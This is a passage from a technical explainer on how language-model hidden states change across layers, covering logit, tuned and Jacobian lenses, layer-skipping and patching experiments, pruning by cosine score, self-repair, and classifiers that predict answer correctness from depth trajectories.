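The answer seems to appear at transition 3 in the direct readout but is present from the start in the weighted readout. Both are correct because they measure different things. The direct readout gives the output of a network that stops at that point, and most of the final value enters $y$ at the last step. The weighted readout gives the output that the state will lead to once the remaining layers have run, which an initial $x$ of 1 already determines.

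A jump in the logit lens can therefore come from the network converting a result it computed earlier into output coordinates. The weighted readout stays constant in this example because the rules are linear and no new information enters between layers. In a transformer, attention keeps bringing in information from other tokens, so even a perfect forecast from one token's state would change with depth.

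### The change at mid-depth in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, on the same ten maths word problems that they used to measure relative length. They compared each reading with the model's final prediction in two ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the final probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability according to the lens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The other is the overlap between the five most likely tokens in each, which ignores their order and their exact probabilities.

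Around the middle of the network, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap rises sharply. At roughly the same depth, relative length drops and the cosine between state and update turns positive. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and does little new computation.

The lens result alone can't establish this. Before mid-depth, the lens would disagree with the final prediction if the model hadn't yet computed the answer, or if it had stored the answer along directions that $W_U$ doesn't read. The positive cosine can't distinguish these cases either, because updates that strengthen what is already in the state would bring the lens closer to the final prediction in both.

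A different experiment gives better support because it doesn't use the output matrix to interpret intermediate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the answer changed. On a simple arithmetic prompt, replacing the states of the problem's tokens affected the prediction until about the middle of the network and had very little effect after that. The later layers must then work mostly with information already present at the answer position, though they could still do a good deal of computation on it.

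### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for differences between layers in how they store information. It gives each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{tuned\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model's weights stay fixed.

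The tuned lens therefore predicts the output well, but its prediction can rely on information that the model doesn't use. Suppose one fits such a map to runs of the toy network that start at $(x, 0, 0)$ for many values of $x$. After transition 2, the state is $(x, 0.1x, 2x)$ and the output will be $x$. The map can predict this perfectly from $x$, $10y$ or $z/2$. The solution with the smallest weights gets 80% of its prediction from $z$ and 0.2% from $y$, although the output depends only on $y$ from this point on. Changing $z$ would therefore change the lens's prediction but not the network's output.

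Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2026, arguing that the tuned lens's training objective is correlational rather than causal. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip the step and show the final answer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026). It takes its map from the network's own derivatives. For a given prompt, one computes how a very small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. Averaging over positions $t$ and prompts $p$ gives one matrix per layer:

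$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling models' training text. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, each prompt takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the state has coordinates. This computation happens once per model, and each later reading takes a single matrix multiplication. The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity, as it is at the last layer.

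Each token has its own direction in the hidden state under this method. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of token $w$ as

$$\frac{(J_\ell^\top \Gamma\, u_w) \cdot h_\ell}{r},$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of the output matrix, $\Gamma$ holds the learned gains of the final normalisation and $r$ is a scale that all tokens share. The derivatives $(1, 10, 0)$ in the toy network are a direction of this kind. They are the output head's $(0, 1, 0)$ carried back through all three transitions.

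The average also covers later positions, so a high-ranking token is one that the state tends to make the model output at some point. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the list as a prediction of the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens names single tokens, which represent some concepts poorly, and that its readings are most informative in intermediate layers, about 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

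The J-lens and the logit lens can give similar results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both to Minerva-7B and counted the prompts with a "suppressed" answer. A prompt could count only if the lens ranked the correct token in its top ten. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. In the first 35%, where the logit lens should be weakest, the counts were 14 and 12. For the four prompts that made the difference in the later band, the J-lens ranked the correct token 8th or 9th and the logit lens ranked it 17th to 21st, so the J-lens's advantage depends partly on the cutoff.

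### What the average assumes

A Jacobian is accurate only for small displacements. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that its usable range shrinks where $f$, the function that the remaining layers compute, curves strongly. But the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole state, which is not a small displacement. This works in the toy network because every rule is linear and none adds a constant. If a layer added 5 to $y$ regardless of its input, the Jacobian would stay the same and the lens would leave out the 5.

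Curvature causes larger errors, and averaging the slope over a range of states can correct some of them. One layer of the tanh network replaces $h$ with $\tanh(5h)$. At $h = 1$ the output is 0.9999 but the slope is only 0.0009, so multiplying the state by the local slope gives 0.0009. The slope averaged over all states between −1 and 1 is 0.9999, which gives the right output at $h = 1$. At $h = 0.1$ the same average gives 0.1, while the true output is 0.46.

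Yan and colleagues offer a general reason for averaging. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the mean Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit to $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. The tanh layer illustrates the error this can cause. For states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit has a slope of 1.45, while the mean slope is 1.00. In one dimension the normalisation would remove this error, but in thousands of dimensions each direction can be off by a different factor, which changes the ranking of tokens.

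Yan and colleagues allow for a non-Gaussian error. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this error and the error from curvature both shrink at layers closer to the output, which would explain why early readings are poor. This trend is more trustworthy than their totals, which add the squared error of the best fit to the squared difference between the two matrices. That sum equals the total error only if the state's coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

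The singular values of a mean Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual ones, and Ostrow and colleagues found that its leading directions differ too. To show what the average keeps, they split the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response in the final states, $\rho_\tau$ is the share that remains after averaging over later positions and $\rho_c$ is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. If a direction's effects in different contexts cancel, $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens doesn't detect the direction. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, likewise caution that a direction may matter in some contexts even if the average Jacobian responds to it weakly.

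Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the lens favours can account for an arbitrarily small share of the hidden state's variance. They cite Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens never describes more than 10% of the state. Two depth trajectories could therefore lie far apart and still give nearly the same lists of tokens.

The split into three factors is exact algebra, but Ostrow and colleagues tested its predictions only on an idealised statistical model and on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Their version of the lens also starts at the next position, so it omits a state's effect on the final state at its own position. This effect is important in Qwen3-8B, where Yan and colleagues counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, over all layers and positions. A lens built only from own-position Jacobians kept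 91% of the original lens's count, and one built without them kept 80%. Using only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest derivatives raised the count by 18%, which suggests that many of the other pairs add noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens deals with this noise by grouping similar states. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using weights fitted on tasks with a known intermediate step. The lens therefore needs labelled examples as well as the model's derivatives.

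### Recoverable and usable information

Each of these lenses replaces the later layers with its own map. If the correct answer appears in a lens's output, it can be recovered from the state, but the model may be unable to use it in that form, as with the copy in $z$ in the toy network.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured the two properties separately. They gave language models 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single digit as its result. To test whether the answer was recoverable, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) at each layer to predict the digit from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. To test whether it was usable, they moved the same state into a second prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. They subtracted the scores that the second prompt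 produced by itself, to correct for any bias towards certain digits.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the first layer at which both tests succeeded came an average of 10.7 layers after the first layer at which the probe succeeded, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across sixteen models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

By definition, the gap is never negative, because the later landmark also requires the probe to be right. In about a quarter of the samples, the model's own layers gave the right digit before the probe did. Recording the first success can also count lucky guesses, since random guessing among ten digits at each of 28 layers would be right at least once 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the probe a "no digit" option, and their main findings held when they required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

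The usability test is strict because the second prompt doesn't contain the code. In the original run, later layers can still retrieve information about the code through attention. A state that fails the test may therefore be usable in the original run, and part of the 10.7-layer gap could consist of layers that gather the remaining information.

Interventions give some support to the distinction. When the researchers moved states into a neutral prompt and let the model choose any token, it gave the correct answer in 3–18% of cases for states from before the later landmark and in 20–44% for states at the landmark, depending on the type of program. Most transfers therefore still failed. In runs where the correct answer became recoverable but never passed both tests, putting the earlier, recoverable state back into the last few layers produced the right answer 22–38% of the time. So in some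 of these runs, the information had been in a form that the last layers could use, but the layers in between had failed to preserve it.

Failures also occurred at different stages for different programs. When the number of arithmetic steps increased from two to four, the share of runs that passed both tests and still ended in a wrong answer rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. With nested function calls, the answer became recoverable at about the same network depth regardless of the number of nesting levels, but the share of runs that ever passed both tests fell from about 79% with one level to 40% with three.

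## How much the output depends on a single layer transition

A lens or a probe can find an answer in a hidden state, but it takes an intervention to establish that the output depends on what a particular layer did. The simplest intervention is layer skipping. Write $F_{\ell+1}$ for everything the network computes from the state after layer $\ell$ onwards, and suppose the result is a single number, such as the score of the correct token. Normally this computation starts from $h_\ell + \Delta_\ell$. Skipping the layer makes it start from $h_\ell$, and the layer's influence is the resulting drop:

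$$E_\ell = F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell + \Delta_\ell) - F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

Skipping a layer removes its whole update, including any part that is the same for every input. That part can be essential even though it carries no information about the input, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2 7B. Researchers therefore replace the update with its average over many inputs to find out what the layer contributes for a particular input.

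Patching replaces a layer's update with the one the same layer produced for another input. If the toy network starts at $(3, 0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0)$, its output is 3. Patching transition 1's update from that run into the original run raises the output from 1 to 3, so this update alone can produce the difference in output between the two inputs. Patching transition 2's update does not change the output. Patching in the whole state after a layer also brings in the earlier layers' updates, so it tests how much the output depends on the state at that depth rather than on a single transition.

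### Three rankings of the same layers

The toy network's output is 1. Skipping each transition in turn gives the last column of this table:

| Transition | Update length | Gain | Drop in output when skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds $0.1x$ to $y$) | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 (adds $2x$ to $z$) | 2 | 2.41 | 0 |
| 3 (multiplies $y$ by 10) | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |

Ranked from highest to lowest, the transitions are 2, 3, 1 by update length; 3, 2, 1 by gain; and 1, 3, 2 by influence. Transition 1 has the smallest update and gain but the most influence, because without it transition 3 has nothing to multiply.

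The drops are not shares of the output, because they add up to 1.9 for an output of 1. Nine-tenths of the output needs both transition 1 and transition 3, so skipping either one removes that part, and it is counted in both drops. Skipping both transitions lowers the output by 1.0.

Two other calculations do give shares. The final state is the starting state plus all the updates, and the three updates directly add 0.1, 0 and 0.9 to $y$. This direct effect leaves out a layer's effect on later layers' updates. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages a layer's effect over every possible order of adding the layers to an empty network. It gives 0.55, 0 and 0.45. For a 32-layer model, exact Shapley values would require testing about 4.3 billion combinations of layers, so researchers can only approximate them.

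### Estimating influence from gradients

Skipping every layer in turn takes one extra run per layer. A first-order estimate covers all the layers with one forward and one backward pass. If $g_{\ell+1}$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the state after layer $\ell$, then

$$E_\ell \approx g_{\ell+1} \cdot \Delta_\ell,$$

summed over tokens if the layer updates more than one. With the derivatives behind the toy network's weighted readout, this gives 1.0, 0 and 0.9. These match the drops exactly because every rule is linear.

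The estimate fails if the slope changes between $h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell+1}$. Suppose only one layer of the tanh network remains after the layer being skipped. If the skipped layer moves the state from 0 to 1, skipping it lowers the output by 0.9999, but the estimate is only 0.0009. If it moves the state from −1 to 0, the drop is again 0.9999, but the estimate is 5. The same problem occurs when a model is confident, because a probability near 1 hardly responds to small changes. Using the token's score before the softmax avoids this at the output but not inside the layers. Using the average gradient along the straight line between the two states gives the exact drop but requires more passes.

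Research on pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, often applies the same idea to weights. *Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, which multiplies each of a layer's weights by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight and adds up the absolute values of the products. If the products kept their signs, their sum over an MLP's last weight matrix would equal the first-order estimate for that MLP's update. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, so contributions of +5 and −5 count as 10 even though their combined effect is zero.

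### Choosing the outcome

The same intervention can change one outcome but not another. If skipping a layer lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gets the answer right, but its loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.11 to 0.51. If the skip only moves probability from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same while the output distribution changes. A skip can also change what later layers add without changing the output.

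Pruning studies often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In May 2026, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues argued for accuracy instead, in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. Their score for layer $\ell$ is

$$R_\ell = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{A - r},$$

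where $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ is its accuracy without the layer and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 0 if the layer makes no difference, 1 if accuracy falls to chance and negative if the model does better without the layer.

Subtracting the score expected from guessing can change how much performance a pruned model appears to keep. Men and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B kept 86% of its average score on 13 tests after pruning removed 27% of its parameters. But on two of those tests, the intact model already scored about what guessing would give (33% with three options and 50% with two). Pruning could hardly lower those scores, so including them makes the retained share look higher.

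### Small steps that the output depends on

Men and colleagues reported a positive relationship between each layer's cosine score and the perplexity after removing that layer. Their theory predicted that the deepest layers would be the most redundant, but they noted that the last layer was an exception. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of the increase came from the MLP, since removing only the MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. They suggested that the last MLP works as part of the output head.

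Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer with a low cosine score can still strongly influence the output. For any set of distinct inputs, any labels for them and any positive number $\epsilon$, however small, there is a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of exactly $\epsilon$. This transformer classifies every input correctly, but misclassifies all of them if that layer is removed.

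The proof constructs a network in which later layers amplify the small change that the crucial layer makes, which the researchers call a snowball effect. Some coordinates in this network also don't affect the prediction, so other layers can make large changes there and get higher cosine scores without being useful.

The toy network meets both. If transition 1 added $0.001x$ instead of $0.1x$, and transition 3 multiplied $y$ by 1,000 instead of 10, the output would still be 1, but transition 1's cosine score would fall from 0.005 to 0.0000005. If the network were used as a classifier that outputs "yes" when $y$ is above 0.5, removing transition 1 would change its output from right to wrong.

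The theorem proves only that such networks can exist. To see how closely trained models resemble them, the researchers removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and would have been outliers. The correlation between cosine score and change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, so these negative correlations mean that higher scores tend to go with larger losses. But the cosine score accounts for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

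The clearest example is layer 16 of OLMo, which has one of the lowest cosine scores in the network, even though removing it cuts accuracy by 66% on average over the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy falls to chance. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 all look nearly irrelevant by cosine score, but removing some of them considerably hurts performance.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by each measure and found that the cosine score gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers, a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good measure would often miss by a place or two. The share of cases they classify as substantial errors, 53.6%, is therefore more informative.

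These results don't necessarily contradict the positive relationship that Men and colleagues saw. The outermost layers tend to have high cosine scores, and removing them tends to do a lot of damage, so including them strengthens the relationship. The cosine score is also nearly the same for every dataset, while the loss of accuracy varies, and a score that doesn't depend on the task can't predict that variation. The two measures also used differently formatted text, which may have weakened the correlation further. The cosine score seems to separate the ends of a network from its middle, but it is a poor guide to how the layers in between rank in importance. This is another reason to doubt labels such as the "idle" layers of Shao and colleagues.

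### Why pruning by cosine score can still work

Making a model smaller only requires finding enough layers it can do without, so a rough ranking of the layers may suffice. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of Llama 3 8B in several ways and tested the results on eight benchmarks, on which the intact model averages 70.0%. They measured each layer either on a benchmark's own training data, which gave a separate pruned model for each benchmark, or on general web text, which gave one pruned model for all eight.

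| Basis for removing layers | Measured on each benchmark's own data | Measured on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Cosine score | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Weight gradients | 52.4% | 56.2% |

Removing layers at random left an average of 37.5%, so the cosine score contains some information. Part of its advantage probably comes from sparing the outermost layers, which a random choice sometimes removes. Accuracy has an advantage in the first column because the benchmarks measure the same thing it does. It does worst on general web text because predicting that text depends on different layers than the benchmarks do. The cosine score depends so little on the task that the choice of text hardly affects it.

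Pruning the model with the cosine score was also faster, taking about nine minutes compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based method, which has to retest every remaining layer after each removal.

Some low-scoring parts of a network do add little. *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) measured the length of the attention update relative to its input in the 40-layer LLaMA 13B. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22 and 0.08 in the last layer. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original with up to 16 attention sublayers removed.

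They explain this with an "attention suppression hypothesis", that deep attention sublayers learn to suppress their own output. They claim that a cosine similarity of 1 between the states before and after a sublayer forces its update to be zero. This is wrong, because an update that points along the state can have any length and still leave the cosine at 1. The measured ratios don't establish suppression either, since a fall from 0.3 to 0.08 could come from a stream that became about four times as long while the attention updates stayed the same length. The removal results are better evidence, because they show that the output hardly depends on these updates, whatever the reason.

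Retraining can also hide a poor choice of which layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned models after removing 25% of the layers, accuracy-based and cosine-based removal scored almost the same (60.5% and 59.6%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect), and even random removal was competitive. With half the layers removed, the scores were 42.2% for accuracy-based removal, 31.2% for cosine-based and 20.5% for random. A pruned model that performs well after retraining may have learned to do without layers that the original model used.

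### Late layers and the current token

Csordás and colleagues used skipping to find out which layers build on one another. They ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 70B twice, once normally and once without layer $s$, and measured how much the update of each later layer $\ell$ changed:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell\|}{\|\Delta_\ell\|},$$

where $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is the update in the second run. In the toy network, skipping transition 1 changes transition 3's update from 0.9 to 0, a relative change of 1, while skipping transition 2 changes no other update. They also measured the distance between the two runs' output probabilities. For both measures they took the largest value over all tokens of their ten maths problems, because some layers might matter only rarely.

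Skipping a layer strongly affected later updates when the layer was in the first half of the network, but only weakly when it was in the second half. Yet the late layers were about as important for the output probabilities as the early ones. The researchers conclude that layers in the second half do important work, but mostly independently of one another.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes the first result more convincing, because if even the most affected token shows only a small change in later updates, the late layers can't depend on each other much. It makes the second result less convincing, because a layer gets a high output score even if it matters for only one token. Layers could therefore have similar scores even if their typical effects differed.

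The weak effect on later updates is also partly geometric. The relative length of updates drops at mid-depth, so skipping a late layer hardly changes the normalised input of the next sublayers. But the output head also reads a normalised state, so if this were the only factor, the effect on the output would be weak too. The late updates presumably point in directions to which the output probabilities are especially sensitive, which fits the logit lens's increasing agreement with the final prediction over the same layers.

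In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed the later tokens' updates, except for a few layers near the top, and changed their predictions much less than skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore don't seem to compute intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens.

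Some decline with depth is unavoidable in this experiment, because a token's state can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers that follow. The last layer's update reaches no other token. But this would produce a gradual decline, which wouldn't explain why layers just past the middle, with dozens of layers still to come, already have so little effect.

The pattern also appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly build on what the network has computed at previous tokens. From around layer 40, all the earlier computation matters, and a single layer combines most of it.

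### Unfamiliar states

A large drop in performance after skipping a layer has two possible causes. The output may depend on what the layer adds to the hidden state, or the later layers may work poorly on a kind of hidden state that never occurred in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found one way that skipping produces such states. Every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the norm of the hidden state, in one early layer by more than 70%, so the norm is too small after a skip.

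To correct this, they multiply the state at the gap by a constant, the average ratio of the missing layer's output size to its input size. Normalisation removes this constant from the next sublayer's input, so the scaling only restores the stream's size relative to the updates that later layers add to it.

Rescaling appears to recover much of the loss. Removing five of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers by cosine score raised average perplexity on three collections of text from 8.5 to 28.7. With rescaling, and with cosine scores recomputed after each removal, it was 14.6. This figure reflects both changes, so it overstates the effect of rescaling alone, although the researchers report that rescaling also helps by itself.

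A small drop when a layer is skipped is easier to interpret, because the unfamiliar state passed to later layers would normally make the drop larger. Skipping therefore gives better evidence that a model can do without a layer than that the layer's contents are essential. For layers with a large effect, such as OLMo's layer 16, it would be worth replacing the update with its average or with one from another input, since both keep the state closer to what later layers normally receive.

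### When later layers compensate

Skipping a layer can also underestimate what it does, because other layers may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the most likely next token. Another layer's contribution changed to make up for the loss. The study also found that late MLP layers normally lower the most likely token's score. Each intervention affected only a few later layers. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect.

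This compensation is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested it on text from the full training distribution by removing individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but later components didn't fully restore the removed head's direct effect. The degree of repair varied a lot between prompts, and on some prompts the later layers overcorrected.

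One mechanism they describe is the final normalisation. Suppose the correct token's score is 6 before normalisation and the final state has length 10. An attention head contributes 2 of those points, and its output has length 5 and is at right angles to the rest of the state. Removing the head lowers the score to 4 but also shortens the state to 8.7. Dividing the score by the length gives 0.60 before the removal and 0.46 after it. Dividing by the original length would have given 0.40 after the removal. Normalisation therefore offsets almost a third of the loss without any later layer recomputing anything.

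Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Small sets of neurons normally cancel part of the head's output, so they have less to cancel when the head is removed.

A test of whether the output depends on a layer should include the later layers' response to its removal, because a layer that others can replace is dispensable. Self-repair is a problem when measuring how much the layer contributed in the original run. For that, one should hold the later updates fixed and measure the direct effect. In the toy network, transition 1 has a direct effect of 0.1 and a total effect of 1.0, because transition 3 amplifies transition 1's update. Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct one. If transition 3 instead set $y$ to 1 whatever its input, transition 1 would still have a direct effect of 0.1, but skipping it would not change the output.

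### Layers that can replace one another

Skipping layers one at a time can make a whole group of layers look unimportant. Suppose a coordinate starts at 0, two layers each add 1 to it, and the output is the smaller of that coordinate and 1. Skipping either layer alone has no effect, but skipping both lowers the output by 1. Here the effects of the single skips add up to less than the joint effect, whereas in the toy network they add up to more.

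Hinostroza and colleagues found such interactions when they pruned Mistral for maths problems. Removing the eight least relevant layers all at once left an accuracy of 0.22. When they instead removed one layer at a time and remeasured the relevance of the remaining layers after each step, they removed a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44. Layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after they removed some of the later layers. Layer 31 became less important once layer 23 was gone. The researchers speculate that layer 31 had been correcting harmful effects of layer 23.

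The cosine score misses most of the effect that a single layer transition has on the output. Removing a layer can't change earlier layers' scores, because their states stay the same. In these experiments, removing a layer only raised the scores of later layers.

The damage from removing a group of layers also depends on where the layers are. Yun and colleagues removed seven of the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B. When they chose the layers by cosine score, average perplexity on three text collections rose from 13.7 to 263. When they grouped layers with similar states into clusters and spread the removals across the clusters, it rose only to 27.9. The choice of method made less difference in Llama 3.1 8B, where perplexity was 67.2 with the cosine score and 42.0 with clusters. In another comparison, they removed neighbouring layers as a block. The choice of block evidently mattered more than its size,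 since Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of more than 2,000 with seven layers missing but 183 with nine missing.

### One layer, different tasks

A layer's influence also depends on the task. In tests by Hinostroza and colleagues, removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths set and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set. A single importance score per layer would average over these differences.

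The same problem affects claims about whole types of task. According to Hinostroza and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues used cosine similarity to choose which layers to prune and concluded that reasoning tasks need the deeper layers more than factual recall does. When Hinostroza's group instead chose layers to remove from Llama 3 8B by their effect on accuracy, the model still scored above 75% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, with 22% of its layers gone. On GSM8K's maths problems, it lost little accuracy with two layers removed. Part of the apparent need for every layer therefore came from choosing layers by cosine similarity.

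Pruning can also damage one ability far more than another. When Men and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. An MMLU answer is a choice among four options, while a summary requires many correct tokens in a row, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

Harder problems might be expected to rely more on late layers, since each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

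$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later layers' updates at future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by influence. It stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions from another dataset that required different numbers of reasoning steps. They used 20 examples per level, so a small shift could have escaped them, but they found no sign that the models compute the steps of a longer problem in successively deeper layers.

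## What the shape of the path predicts about a model's answers

Researchers can also train a classifier on depth trajectories to predict a label such as "right answer" or "wrong answer". They run the model on many labelled examples and compute the updates between layers. They then either summarise the updates in a few numbers, such as path length, or feed the whole sequence to a second, much smaller network. If the classifier does well on examples outside its training data, the path contains information about the label.

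This is a low standard, because the hidden state at a single layer, the model's confidence in its output or even the length of the answer may contain the same information. A classifier built on paths is worth building only if it outperforms these simpler predictors, preferably on new datasets and models too. Most studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to get the higher scores.

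### Right and wrong answers to set questions

Damirchi and colleagues ran language models on a question followed by one candidate answer and tried to tell from the path whether the answer was right. They started with fixed measures, including update length, its change from layer to layer, two kinds of curvature and path length. Update length did best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's own choices across four benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5 14B were even less consistent. This was the case even though the researchers knew the right answers when they looked for rules.

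They then trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, on the updates from all layers and tokens. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the middle-layer state of the answer's last token. They trained each classifier on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the other datasets across eight training sets was 70.4% for the LSTM and 64.6% for the probe.

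The individual results behind the average vary widely. After training on SocialIQA, the LSTM scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 72.2% for the probe, although the paper describes the LSTM's losses as marginal. One of its wins is suspiciously large. After training on ARC-Challenge, it scored 96.9% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, 12 points more than the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's lead over the probe after training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

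The LSTM also sees much more of the network than the probe does. This table gives the average accuracy on new datasets when the classifiers read different parts of the record (a dash means no reported result):

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: one state, last token, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
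| LSTM: all tokens, middle layer | 70.4% | 70.8% | – |
| LSTM: last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% | – |
| LSTM: updates, all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| LSTM: states, all tokens and layers | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Order-blind network: updates, all tokens and layers | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

Following the last token through all layers adds three to five points to the probe's score. Choosing a better layer for the probe would recover only part of that gain, since the best of the top 16 layers raised the probe's average by about one to two points, so depth does seem to help. But updates have no clear advantage over states, which did better for two of the three training sets.

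The last row is weaker evidence than it seems that the path's shape matters. The order-blind network passes each update through the same small network and averages the results, which discards information about which layer each update came from. Giving the network each update's layer might be enough to close the gap, without any information about how one update follows another.

Llama's own choices, made after seeing a few solved examples, averaged 75.7% accuracy over nine datasets. The LSTM had a higher average when trained on three of the eight training sets. The study did not control for answer length, and each language model needed its own classifier, so transfer between models remains untested. The candidate answers came from the datasets, and a model may behave differently when reading a wrong answer it was given than when producing its own.

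### Correct answers with more movement

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, studied answers that the models generated themselves. They measured two distances for each token $t$ and layer $\ell$:

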